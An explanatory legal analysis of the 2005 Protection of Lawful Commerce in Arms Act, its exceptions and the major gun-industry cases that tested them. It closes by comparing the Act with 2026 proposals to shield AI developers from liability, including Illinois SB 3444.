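# The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act as a model for AI liability shields

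## What the 2005 gun law bars and what it still allows

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) is a U.S. federal law that stops most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. President George W. Bush signed it on October 26, 2005. It is a liability shield, meaning a statute that defeats certain suits for damages or keeps them out of court. The shield has six exceptions, and much of the litigation since 2005 has been about how broad they are. In 2026 the law also became a reference point in the debate over whether legislators should protect AI developers from suits about other people's misuse of their models.

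### How an injury suit works

PLCAA bars some claims that ordinary injury law, known as tort law, would otherwise allow. Tort law is mostly state law, and judges built much of it case by case (the "common law"). In a negligence suit, the injured person must show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so and thereby caused the harm. In a product liability suit, a maker can owe damages because its product had a defect in design or manufacture.

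Causation is usually the difficult part of a gun suit. In *Brady v. Walmart Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland explained that the state's test requires that the defendant's conduct actually produced the injury and that the injury was of a kind the defendant should have expected. A proximate cause is one close enough to the injury for the law to assign responsibility. Another person's intervening act breaks the chain of causation only if it was so extraordinary that the defendant could not have anticipated it.

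A third person's crime does not automatically free the supplier from liability, though supporters of PLCAA often write as if it did. *Victories & Challenges As The Protection Of Lawful Commerce In Arms Act* (2026), in the National Rifle Association's magazine America's 1st Freedom, overstates the long-standing rule that it says the law restates, presenting it as a rule that nobody is liable for a stranger's crime. Even the law professor Jonathan Turley (2026), who thinks juries have gone too far against gun sellers, says only that such a crime usually cuts off proximate cause. For example, a shop that sells a pistol to a man who has just said whom he means to shoot will struggle to argue that the shooting was unforeseeable.

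Juries normally decide foreseeability, and a defendant can spend years and a great deal of money before a case reaches one. Much of PLCAA's value to the gun industry comes from letting judges dismiss cases early.

### From the city lawsuits to the statute

Victims of gun violence began suing manufacturers and dealers in the 1980s, and cities followed in 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 gun stores and 4 distributors, arguing that the industry had created a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with the public's safety) and raised the city's police, fire and hospital costs. New Orleans had already sued gun makers, arguing that they were negligent because they did not adopt technology that would let only the registered owner fire the weapon. Levin and Lytton's *The Contours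 of Gun Industry Immunity* puts the number of municipal suits at more than thirty.

The plaintiffs mostly lost. Judges often found the link between a manufacturer's conduct and a particular shooting too weak, and in 2023 Levin and Lytton could find no manufacturer that had ever faced a lasting court judgment over criminal misuse of its guns. But the industry also worried about the cost of defending itself. John Coale, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told the *Washington Post* in 2000 that "the legal fees alone are enough to bankrupt the industry", a remark that America's 1st Freedom still quotes.

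Senator Larry Craig, the bill's sponsor, called the suits a "trend of abusive litigation" that offended common sense and did nothing to curb gun crime. Senator Dianne Feinstein answered that the bill rewrote traditional liability law, under which a negligent company can owe damages even if someone else is also to blame. She said it would give gun companies "an immunity no other industry in America has today". Craig denied that it was an immunity bill.

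Senator Jack Reed, who opposed the law, argued that talk of a litigation crisis was exaggerated because only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the gun industry. That figure counts each suit once, however many defendants it had, and Chicago's suit alone had 38. Supporters feared that a single successful case could destroy companies, and the small number of suits doesn't rule that out. But supporters had little public evidence for their prediction of ruin, because most gun companies are privately owned and outsiders could not see what they were spending on lawyers.

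Congress stated its case for the law in the statute's findings. One describes the making, sale and use of guns as already "heavily regulated by Federal, State, and local laws", and cites three federal statutes as examples, among them the Gun Control Act of 1968. In another, Congress accuses the plaintiffs of using the courts to get around the legislature. Together, these findings imply that judges and juries should not add to the rules legislatures have already set. Levin and Lytton take this reasoning seriously and argue that PLCAA, properly read, blocks suits based on judge-made law but leaves states free to pass statutes that victims can sue under. The statute's definitions partly reflect the premise that the industry is regulated, since a gun manufacturer, importer or dealer gets the shield only if it holds a federal license.

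### Does the suit fall under the ban?

Courts apply PLCAA in two steps, according to Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a handbook by lawyers who sue the gun industry for a gun-control group. A judge first asks whether the case is a "qualified civil liability action", the statute's name for the suits it bars. If it is, the judge then asks whether an exception allows it to proceed.

The definition, as given in Everytown Law's *Appendix*, covers any civil or administrative proceeding against a manufacturer or seller of guns, ammunition or their parts, or against a trade association, that results from "criminal or unlawful misuse" of the product. The misuse can be the plaintiff's own or a third party's. The plaintiff can be a person, a company or a government, so the law reaches the city suits. The definition covers suits for damages, injunctions, fines and nearly every other remedy.

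The statute's definition of a barred suit doesn't include the word "solely", but its purposes section speaks of harm "solely caused" by criminals. Plaintiffs have therefore argued that a company whose own carelessness contributed to a shooting falls outside the ban. In an earlier ruling in the Maryland case, *Brady v. Walmart Inc* (2022), the court rejected this argument for two reasons. Congress used the word "sole" elsewhere in the same section as the definition, so its absence from the definition looks deliberate. And if a seller's own negligence were enough to escape the ban, the exception for certain negligent sellers would be unnecessary. That reasoning seems right on the text, but it makes the law wider than its stated purpose, because a company can be partly at fault for a shooting and still be immune unless an exception applies.

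### The six exceptions

PLCAA lets these actions go ahead:

1. A suit against someone convicted under a federal law on transferring guns for use in crime, or under a comparable state felony law. The plaintiff must be a person whom the recipient's crime directly harmed.
2. A suit against a seller for negligent entrustment or negligence per se. Negligent entrustment means supplying a gun to someone the seller knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to use it dangerously, and who then does. Negligence per se is the rule that breaking a safety law can itself count as negligence.
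3. A suit against a manufacturer or seller that knowingly broke a statute, state or federal, "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns or ammunition. The breach must also have been a proximate cause of the harm. Lawyers call this the predicate exception, because the suit rests on an underlying (predicate) violation.
4. A suit for breach of contract or warranty in connection with the purchase.
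5. A suit for death, injury or property damage resulting directly from a defect in design or manufacture, when someone used the product as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
6. A proceeding by the Attorney General to enforce the main federal gun statutes.

The exceptions lift the ban but don't create a right to sue, so a plaintiff also needs a valid claim under another law, usually state law. The second exception applies only to sellers, and an Illinois court relied on that limit in 2025 when it dismissed an entrustment claim against Smith & Wesson. Manufacturers therefore mostly face suits under the predicate exception. The Sandy Hook families relied on it in their suit against the rifle maker Remington, whose insurers settled, and Mexico relied on it in its suit against Smith & Wesson, which Mexico lost at the Supreme Court.

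Under the defect exception, if a "volitional act that constituted a criminal offense" caused the gun to fire, "then such act shall be considered the sole proximate cause" of the resulting harm. Ordinary tort law would let a jury decide that a robber and a badly designed pistol had both contributed to a death. This clause bars that finding when the shooter's deliberate act was a crime. A hunter whose rifle explodes in his hands can still sue the manufacturer, but the New Orleans theory, that a gun should not fire for a thief, fails in exactly the cases the city cared about.

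The Senate considered and dropped a further exception, proposed by Senator Carl Levin, that would have allowed suits where a company's gross negligence or recklessness was a proximate cause of death or injury. Gross negligence is an extreme lapse in care; recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. The Congressional Research Service reports that earlier versions of the bill included Levin's amendment, but the final law does not. The omission matters most for manufacturers. Plaintiffs have long alleged that some gun makers keep supplying shops they know are the source of an unusually large number of crime guns. A jury might well find that reckless, but no exception clearly applies unless the manufacturer knowingly broke a statute.

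### Two dealers in court

On June 25, 2012, a Missouri mother called Odessa Gun & Pawn and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. The shop sold her one anyway, and the daughter killed her father with it. The mother sued, and in *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016) the Missouri Supreme Court found the law's definition of a barred suit unambiguous and declined to use the law's purposes to narrow it. The court then allowed her negligent entrustment claim to proceed.

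The shop's best argument was that people "entrust" only what they still own, as when a parent lends a car to a drunk son, whereas a seller gives up control. The Missouri court disagreed, and Everytown Law's *Negligent Entrustment Exception* lists courts in several other states that also apply the doctrine to sales. The Texas Supreme Court, however, held in 2021 that the state's entrustment claim applies to lenders but not sellers. PLCAA supplies no claim of its own, so how much the federal exception helps depends on state law, and a Texas family with the same facts as the Delanas could not rely on an entrustment claim.

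*Delana* was a strong case because the telephone call warned the shop about one particular buyer. Courts have been reluctant to accept claims without such a warning. In 2019 a federal court in New York rejected the argument that mass shooters use AR-15 rifles so often that selling one to anyone is negligent.

*Brady v. Walmart* is more complicated. On November 9, 2019, Jacob Mace, a 23-year-old maintenance worker at a Walmart store in Maryland, messaged colleagues that he was suicidal and told one of them that he planned to buy a gun. She testified that she warned the store's second in command, Brennan Jones, and both recalled her asking about a list that would stop Walmart from selling him one. Jones asked a human resources manager, who told him that no such list existed. Walmart's head office had in fact set one up in October 2018, but few employees knew of it. Mace spent three days in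 the hospital, then returned to work and told Jones that he was fine. On November 15 he bought a shotgun from a colleague at the sporting goods counter, saying that it was for his wife, and killed himself within hours.

The case almost fell outside PLCAA because suicide is not a crime in Maryland. Walmart pointed to a local rule against firing a gun on someone else's land without the owner's written permission. Mace had died in a shopping center's parking lot, and the company that owned it confirmed that it had given nobody permission. The Maryland district court therefore held in 2024 that the suit was a qualified civil liability action, which meant that a minor offense with no real connection to the family's complaint was enough to bring the suit under PLCAA.

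The family did better at the second step. Maryland bars people with a mental disorder and a history of violence, including violence against themselves, from possessing certain guns. Walmart objected that this rule covers possession, not sale. The court replied that the rule can apply to a seller who helps a barred person get a gun, and that PLCAA requires only a statute "applicable to" sales. Walmart also objected that no single employee knew about both Mace's state of mind and the purchase. The court applied an old principle of corporate law that treats managers' knowledge as the company's if their job is to pass it on, and Walmart's policy required managers to report an imminent risk of self-harm. The negligent entrustment claim also survived. The court left it to a jury to decide what Walmart knew and whether the suicide was foreseeable.

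In January 2026 the jury awarded the family $10.5 million. According to Turley, about $8 million of that was for non-economic losses, and a state cap may reduce that portion. No later ruling changing the award had been found by early December 2026.

Turley objects that the verdict gives employers no clear limit to their duty. It leaves unclear how long the store should have refused to sell to Mace, and how many colleagues it could have told about his health before he had a privacy claim. The salesman did not know Mace was at risk, and Mace lied to him. *Walmart Held Liable Over Gun Sale to Suicidal Employee* (2026), from the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, asks whether Walmart would also owe damages if Mace had bought rat poison. These are fair concerns about the duty in general, but they are weaker when applied to this store. Walmart's written policy already required staff to refuse a sale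 if they had any reason to think a customer might hurt himself, and nobody could overrule a refusal. The store had a warning about Mace, but it did not reach the salesman.

Other dealers have lost in court. In 2015 a jury awarded $5.7 million to two Milwaukee police officers against Badger Guns, which had sold a pistol to an obvious stand-in for the real buyer. The case then settled for $1 million. In July 2026 a Kentucky jury ordered an online seller of gun-building kits and its parent company to pay more than $104 million over a teenager's death, on claims of negligence and negligent entrustment, as KBTX's *Family awarded over $100 million from ghost gun company* (2026) reported. Levin and Lytton explain that dealers are easier to sue than manufacturers because suits against dealers usually allege that they broke a federal rule at the moment of sale, which helps plaintiffs with both proximate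 cause and the predicate exception.

### State shields, and what the law did to gun supply

State law may still block a suit that PLCAA allows. Everytown Law's *Special Topic* (2026) counts thirty-two states with their own immunity laws as of early 2026. Many of these laws restrict only suits by cities and counties. Others apply to private victims, and some make the loser pay the other side's legal fees. In Indiana, a court that finds a claim barred under the state's law must dismiss it and award the defendant its legal fees. The parents of Jessica Ghawi, whom a gunman killed in the 2012 shooting at a movie theater in Aurora, Colorado, sued the ammunition seller LuckyGunner and other companies. They lost, and the court ordered them to pay more than $258,000 in legal fees, later reduced to $203,000. Colorado repealed its immunity law in 2023 and named the replacement after their daughter.

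There is little evidence on what PLCAA did to the gun market. The Congressional Research Service cites one study, by Mark Gius (2024), which found that the law increased the production and sale of handguns but had minimal effect on long guns. That fits both the supporters' claim that lawsuits were holding back supply and the critics' claim that the shield put more handguns into circulation. PLCAA protects rifles and handguns alike, so perhaps the earlier suits threatened handgun makers more, or perhaps something else was driving handgun demand. It is hard to tell which, because the law took effect in every state on the same day, leaving none for comparison. Annual US gun production nearly tripled between 2000 and 2020, from 3.9 million to 11.3 million, according to figures that Levin and Lytton cite, but those years also included the Supreme Court's 2008 decision recognizing an individual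 right to own a gun.

A finding about gun supply also does not establish an effect on deaths. Levin and Lytton say they do not know whether successful suits against the industry would reduce gun violence, and they suggest that litigation may be one of the few ways to get the information from companies that researchers would need to find out.

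## How the exceptions were tested, from Sandy Hook to Mexico

Most disputes over PLCAA's exceptions have concerned which statutes count as "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns under the predicate exception. Congress gave two kinds of example, both close to the point of sale: falsifying or omitting the records that gun sellers must keep, and helping to sell a gun to someone barred by federal law from having one. It did not say how much further the phrase reaches. If it covers any statute that a court could apply to a gun sale, cities could use general laws against endangering the public to bring the lawsuits that Congress wanted to stop. But if it covers only statutes about guns, a company could advertise a rifle as ideal for murder in any state without a gun-specific law against doing so.

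### Nuisance laws and the word "applicable"

New York City sued gun manufacturers and wholesalers in 2000, alleging that they knowingly supplied the illegal market. The companies moved to dismiss the case on the day PLCAA became law. In response, the city cited a state criminal statute against unlawful or unreasonable conduct that knowingly or recklessly endangers a considerable number of people. The statute doesn't mention guns, but the city argued that "applicable" in PLCAA's exception means capable of being applied. The companies argued that only a statute expressly regulating their industry qualified.

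In *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which includes New York and Connecticut, rejected both readings. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court held that the exception covers statutes that expressly regulate guns, that courts have applied to gun sales and marketing, or that clearly "implicate the purchase and sale of firearms". The nuisance statute fit none of these categories, so the city lost. The word "implicate" is hardly more precise than the phrase it was meant to explain, and later plaintiffs used that imprecision in their arguments.

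*Ileto v. Glock* (2009) arose from a 1999 attack in Los Angeles, in which a gunman wounded five people at a Jewish community center and then killed a postal worker, Joseph Ileto. California had written its common law of negligence and nuisance into its civil code, so the plaintiffs could argue that the defendants had violated a statute. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West Coast, held that common-law claims stay barred even when a state has codified them. Under the plaintiffs' reading, the same claim would succeed in California and fail in a state that had left its tort law to judges, which is hard to reconcile with a national rule. The court also noted that Congress had expressly preserved two common-law claims, negligent entrustment and negligence per se, which it would have had little reason to do if the predicate exception allowed the rest.

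An Indiana appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2007, allowing the city of Gary to rely on the state's public nuisance statute. The Ninth Circuit gave that decision little weight because Gary had also alleged breaches of gun regulations.

Plaintiffs who could point to a gun-specific statute did better. In *Williams v. Beemiller* (2012), a New York appeals court let a wounded student sue over a dealer's sale of 87 handguns to a trafficker in one transaction, because he alleged knowing violations of federal record-keeping rules. But a gun-specific statute may not be enough. A 1990 District of Columbia law made manufacturers of assault weapons liable for injuries regardless of fault. The District's highest court held in 2008 that the law did not qualify as a predicate because it set no standard of conduct for a manufacturer to violate.

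### Sandy Hook and the marketing claim

On December 14, 2012, a 20-year-old man killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. He used a Bushmaster XM15-E2S, a semi-automatic rifle that his mother had bought legally in 2010. In *Soto v. Bushmaster*, the families of nine victims sued Remington, which owned the Bushmaster brand, along with the rifle's distributor and the shop that sold it.

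The families' most ambitious theory was that selling this kind of rifle to civilians at all is negligent entrustment, because some buyer will predictably use it for a massacre. The Connecticut Supreme Court rejected this theory in 2019 because the families had not alleged that the distributor, the shop or the mother was likely to misuse the rifle. The families also argued that selling such a rifle to the public was an unfair trade practice in itself. They brought this claim too late, because state law allowed three years and they sued more than four years after the sale.

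The families' remaining claim was that Remington had advertised the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings" rather than for hunting, target practice or self-defense. The gunman had dreamed as a child of joining the Army, and the families argued that the military theme led him to choose this rifle from the several guns available to him. Connecticut's Unfair Trade Practices Act forbids unfair or deceptive conduct in any business but has no provisions on guns, so the families needed the court to accept a general consumer law as a predicate.

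The court held, by four votes to three, that Connecticut's trade practices law was "applicable" to the sale or marketing of guns. It cited dictionaries from the time of PLCAA's passage, which defined "applicable" mainly as capable of being applied. It reasoned that states had traditionally used consumer law to police the dangerous marketing of products, and that Congress must have known this. It also cited PLCAA's finding about harm "solely caused by others", and an assurance from the bill's sponsor, Senator Larry Craig, that the bill would not "bar the courthouse doors" to victims of the industry's misdeeds. The court said its ruling was consistent with *Beretta* because Connecticut courts had applied the trade practices law to gun sales before.

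The reliance on earlier cases is more persuasive than the dictionary argument, since it brings the Connecticut law within one of *Beretta*'s categories. The dictionary argument is close to the reading that the Second Circuit rejected as too broad. The dissenting justices thought that Congress's own examples pointed to statutes specifically about guns, and that including a general law against unfairness would make the exception broad enough to defeat the rule. In November 2019 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Remington's appeal.

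The families had won only the right to try to prove their case. The court had to assume at this stage that their allegations were true, and the majority warned that showing a link between the advertisements and the killings might be a "Herculean task". The gunman had not bought the rifle, and because he was dead, a jury would have had to infer what he had seen of the company's advertising and how he had understood it.

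### The Remington settlement

No jury heard the case. On February 15, 2022, the Sandy Hook families announced a $73 million settlement, and the Congressional Research Service gives the same figure. Remington's four insurers agreed to pay it, and the families' lawyers said it was all the coverage available. The company had offered about $33 million the previous summer.

Remington had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and again in 2020. The first filing had little lasting effect on the suit, but in the second, a court approved the company's breakup, and several buyers took its brands and factories. By 2022 the case no longer involved an operating gun maker with a reputation to defend or future suits to worry about, so insurers had to decide whether to risk a trial over the deaths of first-graders.

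The families had also insisted on disclosure, and the settlement left them free to publish the thousands of pages of internal company documents they had obtained. Disclosure may matter as much as the money to plaintiffs in later marketing cases, because such evidence normally stays inside the company.

The National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association, countered that insurance companies, not any member of the industry, had decided to settle. It said that the families had never produced evidence that advertising influenced either the mother's purchase or her son's crime, and that Remington would have won at trial. Nobody can now test that prediction, but insurers did make the decision to settle, so the settlement is limited evidence of how a solvent manufacturer would behave.

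The settlement was a contract to end the dispute, so it contains no finding that Remington broke the law or caused the deaths, and it sets no precedent. The 2019 ruling does set a precedent, but it binds only Connecticut's lower courts.

### Mexico's suit against the manufacturers

In 2021 Mexico relied on the same exception, with a different argument, when it sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor, Interstate Arms, over the cost of cartel violence. Mexico alleged in its complaint that half a million guns were trafficked from the United States each year, although the US Government Accountability Office reported that year a Mexican government estimate of 200,000. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, only Smith & Wesson and Interstate Arms remained as defendants.

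Federal laws against gun trafficking plainly concern gun sales, so Mexico did not need a broad reading of the word "applicable". But dealers and smugglers had broken those laws, and Mexico was suing companies that had made the guns or sold them wholesale. It therefore alleged that the companies had aided and abetted the crimes, which would make them responsible for offenses that others committed. It said that the companies kept supplying dealers they knew to be selling illegally, refused to impose controls that would stop this, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to cartels.

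A federal trial judge dismissed Mexico's main claims in 2022, ruling that they were common-law claims and that the predicate exception covers only those brought under a statute. The First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, revived them in 2024. It held that a common-law claim can proceed if a statutory violation underlies it, and it gave weight to Mexico's assertion that the companies knew which dealers were breaking the law.

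On June 5, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion relied heavily on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. The family argued that the companies knew the group was using their services and did too little to remove it. The Court held in *Taamneh* that an aider and abettor must take part in the wrongdoing in a conscious, voluntary and culpable way, and that running a service open to everyone and failing to keep terrorists off it did not meet that standard.

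Applied to guns, the test requires a company to do something that furthers the crime and to intend that the crime succeed. Kagan wrote that aiding and abetting usually concerns particular crimes, so a plaintiff who alleges help with a whole category of crime must show participation that is correspondingly pervasive and culpable. She added that failing to prevent a crime is rarely enough unless the defendant had a separate duty to act, and that an ordinary merchant doesn't become an accomplice merely by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

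Mexico's complaint identified no specific illegal sale that the manufacturers had assisted. Kagan pointed out that the manufacturers mostly sold to independent distributors, and that Mexico had not said which dealers were breaking the law or how the manufacturers would have known. The failure to impose controls was an omission rather than active assistance. The design and marketing allegations also fell short, because military-style rifles are legal and very popular in the United States, and pistols with Spanish names may appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans as well as to cartels.

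The Court contrasted this with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company sold morphine by mail to a small-town doctor in quantities far larger than a legitimate practice would need, and encouraged him to keep buying. A gun maker that kept filling huge orders for one shop it knew was supplying traffickers would be in much the same position.

Plaintiffs will often struggle to plead facts like those, because the evidence of what a manufacturer knew is in its own files, and plaintiffs usually can't get those files until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. Federal law also keeps the government's gun-tracing database out of most litigation. But if courts let vague claims of knowledge proceed, companies would face the expense that PLCAA was supposed to spare them.

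Justices Clarence Thomas and Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately. Thomas suggested that a "violation" under the exception might require an earlier finding of guilt or liability, but left the question for a future case. If the Court adopted that view, few suits could qualify for the exception, because prosecutors and regulators seldom bring such cases against manufacturers. Jackson read PLCAA as a decision to leave gun regulation to legislatures, and faulted Mexico for asking courts to impose rules without tying its claims to particular statutory violations.

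The Court had also agreed to consider whether the manufacturers' conduct was a proximate cause of Mexico's losses, but it decided the case without reaching that question. It also didn't decide whether general consumer laws count as predicates, which left *Soto* intact. The requirement that a company wanted a gun crime to succeed applies when the company is accused as an accomplice. Plaintiffs don't need an accomplice theory if the company itself broke a marketing statute, and states had already begun to pass such statutes. Turley (2026), in *Lock and [Re-]Loaded*, therefore goes too far in presenting the requirement as a limit on the whole exception.

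### State accountability laws

New York passed the first of the new state accountability laws in July 2021. It bars gun companies from knowingly or recklessly endangering public safety through conduct that is unlawful or "unreasonable under all the circumstances". It also requires them to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep their products from being used unlawfully in the state. These include screening to prevent theft and sales to traffickers, straw buyers or people at risk of harming themselves or others. Public officials and injured people can sue over violations. New Jersey followed in 2022, and California, Maryland and other states have also passed such laws.

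Legislators drafted these laws to fit the exception. Dale (2023), in *Help Me Sue a Gun Manufacturer*, advises states to use firearm-specific language and consider amending their marketing statutes, and argues that a 2022 California law will probably qualify for the exception. Levin and Lytton also defend such laws. The argument starts with PLCAA's text, which allows suits over violations of any "State or Federal statute" on gun sales and sets no cut-off date for those statutes. Congress's complaint about a "maverick judicial officer or petit jury" is also much weaker when a legislature creates the duty.

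NSSF and fourteen companies challenged New York's law before the state had enforced it, arguing that PLCAA preempts (overrides) it. All three Second Circuit judges rejected that challenge in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025). The law expressly regulates guns, which is enough under *Beretta*. The companies argued that a predicate must resemble Congress's examples and set concrete obligations, but PLCAA introduces those examples with "including", and courts normally read such lists as illustrations.

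The companies had a stronger argument about state of mind. New York's law covers reckless conduct and does not expressly require proximate cause, while the predicate exception requires a knowing violation that was a proximate cause of the harm. The court answered that some suits would satisfy both laws. If a manufacturer knowingly skipped background checks and illegally sold a gun to a buyer who then shot someone, the victim could sue under either standard. That was enough to defeat the facial challenge, which required the companies to show that the law had no valid application.

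Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but plainly disliked it. In his view, New York had taken the nuisance statute that failed in *Beretta* and added the words "gun industry member". When Governor Andrew Cuomo signed the new law, he said it would "right the wrong" done by PLCAA. Jacobs wrote that Congress had closed a door and did not intend states to "jimmy a window". He expected courts to dismiss individual suits promptly when a plaintiff could not show knowledge or proximate cause. Bearing Arms' *NSSF Asks SCOTUS to Overturn New York 'Public Nuisance' Law* (2026) quotes NSSF's general counsel, Lawrence Keane, as saying that the law was "intended to evade the will of Congress".

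The states have the stronger argument on the text. Congress could have limited the exception to federal statutes, or to laws on record-keeping and illegal buyers, and it did neither. Turley relies partly on rulings such as the Illinois Supreme Court's 2004 rejection of Chicago's nuisance suit, but those judges were declining to extend the common law, not refusing to apply a statute. The critics are more convincing about how vague the new duties are. A company can easily know that it has falsified a record, but it is much less clear what it means to *knowingly* violate a duty of reasonableness, particularly if no court has yet said which controls are reasonable. These laws will bring back much of what PLCAA abolished if judges accept knowledge of the general risk as sufficient, but they may add little outside flagrant cases if judges require knowledge that the conduct was illegal.

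The Supreme Court has so far left the dispute to the lower courts. The industry sought review in February 2026, and the justices refused on June 15, according to the Supreme Court's docket in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc., et al. v. Letitia James* (2026). Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way* takes the refusal as a sign that states still have room to legislate. States do have that room for now, but a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent and is not reliable evidence of how the justices would rule.

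The next test may come from New Jersey. NSSF sued over that state's law in November 2022. In 2023 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, found that NSSF had "jumped the gun", as AP (2023) reported, because the state had not tried to enforce the law. New Jersey then sued Glock and other companies, and NSSF went back to court. A trial judge declined to rule while the state was pursuing an NSSF member. On September 8, 2026, the Third Circuit reversed that decision and held that NSSF has standing, meaning a sufficient stake to bring the case, according to The Shooting Wire's *Third Circuit Allows NSSF Challenge to N.J.'s 'Reasonable Controls' Law* (2026). It did not decide whether PLCAA preempts the law. If the New Jersey law is struck down, the federal appeals courts will disagree, which is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes cases.

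Plaintiffs also continue to use general consumer laws, as the Sandy Hook families did. Karen Lowy and Antonio Harris, who were wounded in a 2022 shooting at the Edmund Burke School in Washington, D.C., sued the makers of the gunman's rifle and equipment. They allege that the companies aimed their marketing at adolescents attracted to violence. JD Supra's *Standing on Shaky Ground* lists Virginia's false advertising and consumer protection laws among their predicates, alongside state and federal machine gun laws. A trial judge dismissed the case, but in February 2026 a divided Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and its neighbors, held that they had standing. Bloomberg Law's *Shooting Victims Revive Deceptive Ad Claims Against Gun Makers* (2026) reported that the court also vacated the ruling that PLCAA bars the suit.

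The companies asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and West Virginia and 21 other states supported them. On December 7, 2026, the Court declined to halt the litigation, according to Edwards (2026) in *Supreme Court Punts on Gun Industry's Latest Legal Fight*.

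## Proposals to shield AI developers, set beside the gun law

Two proposals from early 2026 would have given AI developers some of the protection that PLCAA gives gun companies, though neither mentions that law. One is a single sentence in a White House policy document, and the other was a short bill in the Illinois Senate.

### One sentence from the White House

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on March 20, is a list of recommendations to Congress. In the final part, on preemption, the administration asks Congress to replace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" with one national standard, and adds that states should have no power to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". It gives no definitions or exceptions.

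Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with guns six days later in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They are lawyers at Jenner & Block, which advises companies. They wrote that the sentence could lead to "a significant potential liability shield" resembling PLCAA or Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from suits over what their users post. They also called the framework a wish list. The size of the shield it would produce depends heavily on what "penalize" means.

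A penalty could mean only a fine or other punishment imposed by the state, or it could also include damages awarded to a victim who sues. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework* takes the broader view, describing the target as state laws that "impose liability on AI developers for certain third-party uses". The framework's section on children gives this reading some support because it warns Congress against "open-ended liability" that could cause excessive litigation. But the White House also tells Congress not to preempt state "laws of general applicability", such as those against fraud. Negligence law is among the most general state law and so may fall within that exception, although most of it comes from judges and the framework never mentions the common law.

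The phrase "for a third party's unlawful conduct" is no clearer. A victim who sues a developer will normally say she is suing over the developer's own carelessness, and the framework leaves open whether such a suit would be barred. In 2005, Senator Feinstein made this argument for victims suing gun companies, but Congress barred most of their suits.

If Congress enacted both the ban on penalties and the protection for general laws, it would nearly reverse how most courts have read PLCAA's predicate exception. Plaintiffs in gun cases do best under statutes written for the industry and have mostly failed under general laws, with the Sandy Hook case as the main exception. The framework would preserve general laws but block AI-specific ones, so a state could not pass an AI version of New York's gun industry accountability law. That would be a strange result for anyone who admires PLCAA for leaving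 policy to legislatures.

The proposal had critics in both parties. Cooper and colleagues noted that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, declined to endorse it, and that more than 50 Republican state lawmakers had urged the White House to stop trying to block state AI laws. Blackburn had published her own draft two days before the framework. According to Alston & Bird, another law firm, her draft differs from the framework on developers' liability and would repeal Section 230.

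### What SB 3444 would have covered

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on February 4, 2026. The bill would have protected developers of "frontier" models from liability for "critical harms". It defined a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 computational operations to train or costs more than $100 million in computing. It defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused or "materially enabled" by such a model.

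The harm must also either involve the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or result from conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) described the shield as if it covered any event above the numerical thresholds, but the bill is much narrower. The shield would not apply if a man used a chatbot's advice to commit an ordinary crime, however many people he hurt.

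SB 3444 would also have gone further than PLCAA by protecting the developer even when no human had misused the product. The gun law assumes that someone did, so the victim can in principle sue the criminal, even if he has no money. If a model carried out a cyberattack by itself, there might be no criminal to sue. The victims could then have sued only whoever deployed the model, if that was someone other than the developer.

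A developer would have lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In this respect the bill was more favorable to victims than PLCAA, because Congress left Senator Levin's exception for gross negligence and recklessness out of the gun law. But the bill had no equivalent of PLCAA's exceptions for negligent entrustment and defective products. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the drafters were "setting the bar very low" for developers, since fault typically doesn't matter when a company's highly dangerous activity injures someone. People injured by blasting, for example, often don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Lior also said that intent would be very hard to prove. She is probably right, though a plaintiff could try to show recklessness instead, perhaps by citing warnings from the company's own staff.

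To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its safety assessments at release. The protocol had to describe, among other things, the developer's tests, the thresholds at which it would act, and its plans for monitoring a model it deployed itself. The developer would have chosen the tests and thresholds and could have redacted trade secrets. The duty to follow the protocol ended at release, so a company that neglected its monitoring afterwards could have kept the shield unless its neglect was reckless. A developer didn't have to publish anything new if it foresaw no material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated.

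Developers with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting safety requirements adopted under the European Union's AI Act, or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate their models. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's demands "a very weak requirement" for "near total protection from liability" in extreme events.

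SB 3444 might have saved developers less in legal fees than PLCAA saves gun makers. A judge can often dismiss a gun suit on the complaint alone. Under SB 3444, the court would have had to decide whether the developer was reckless and whether it had followed its own protocol. Those are factual questions, and most of the evidence would have been in the company's files.

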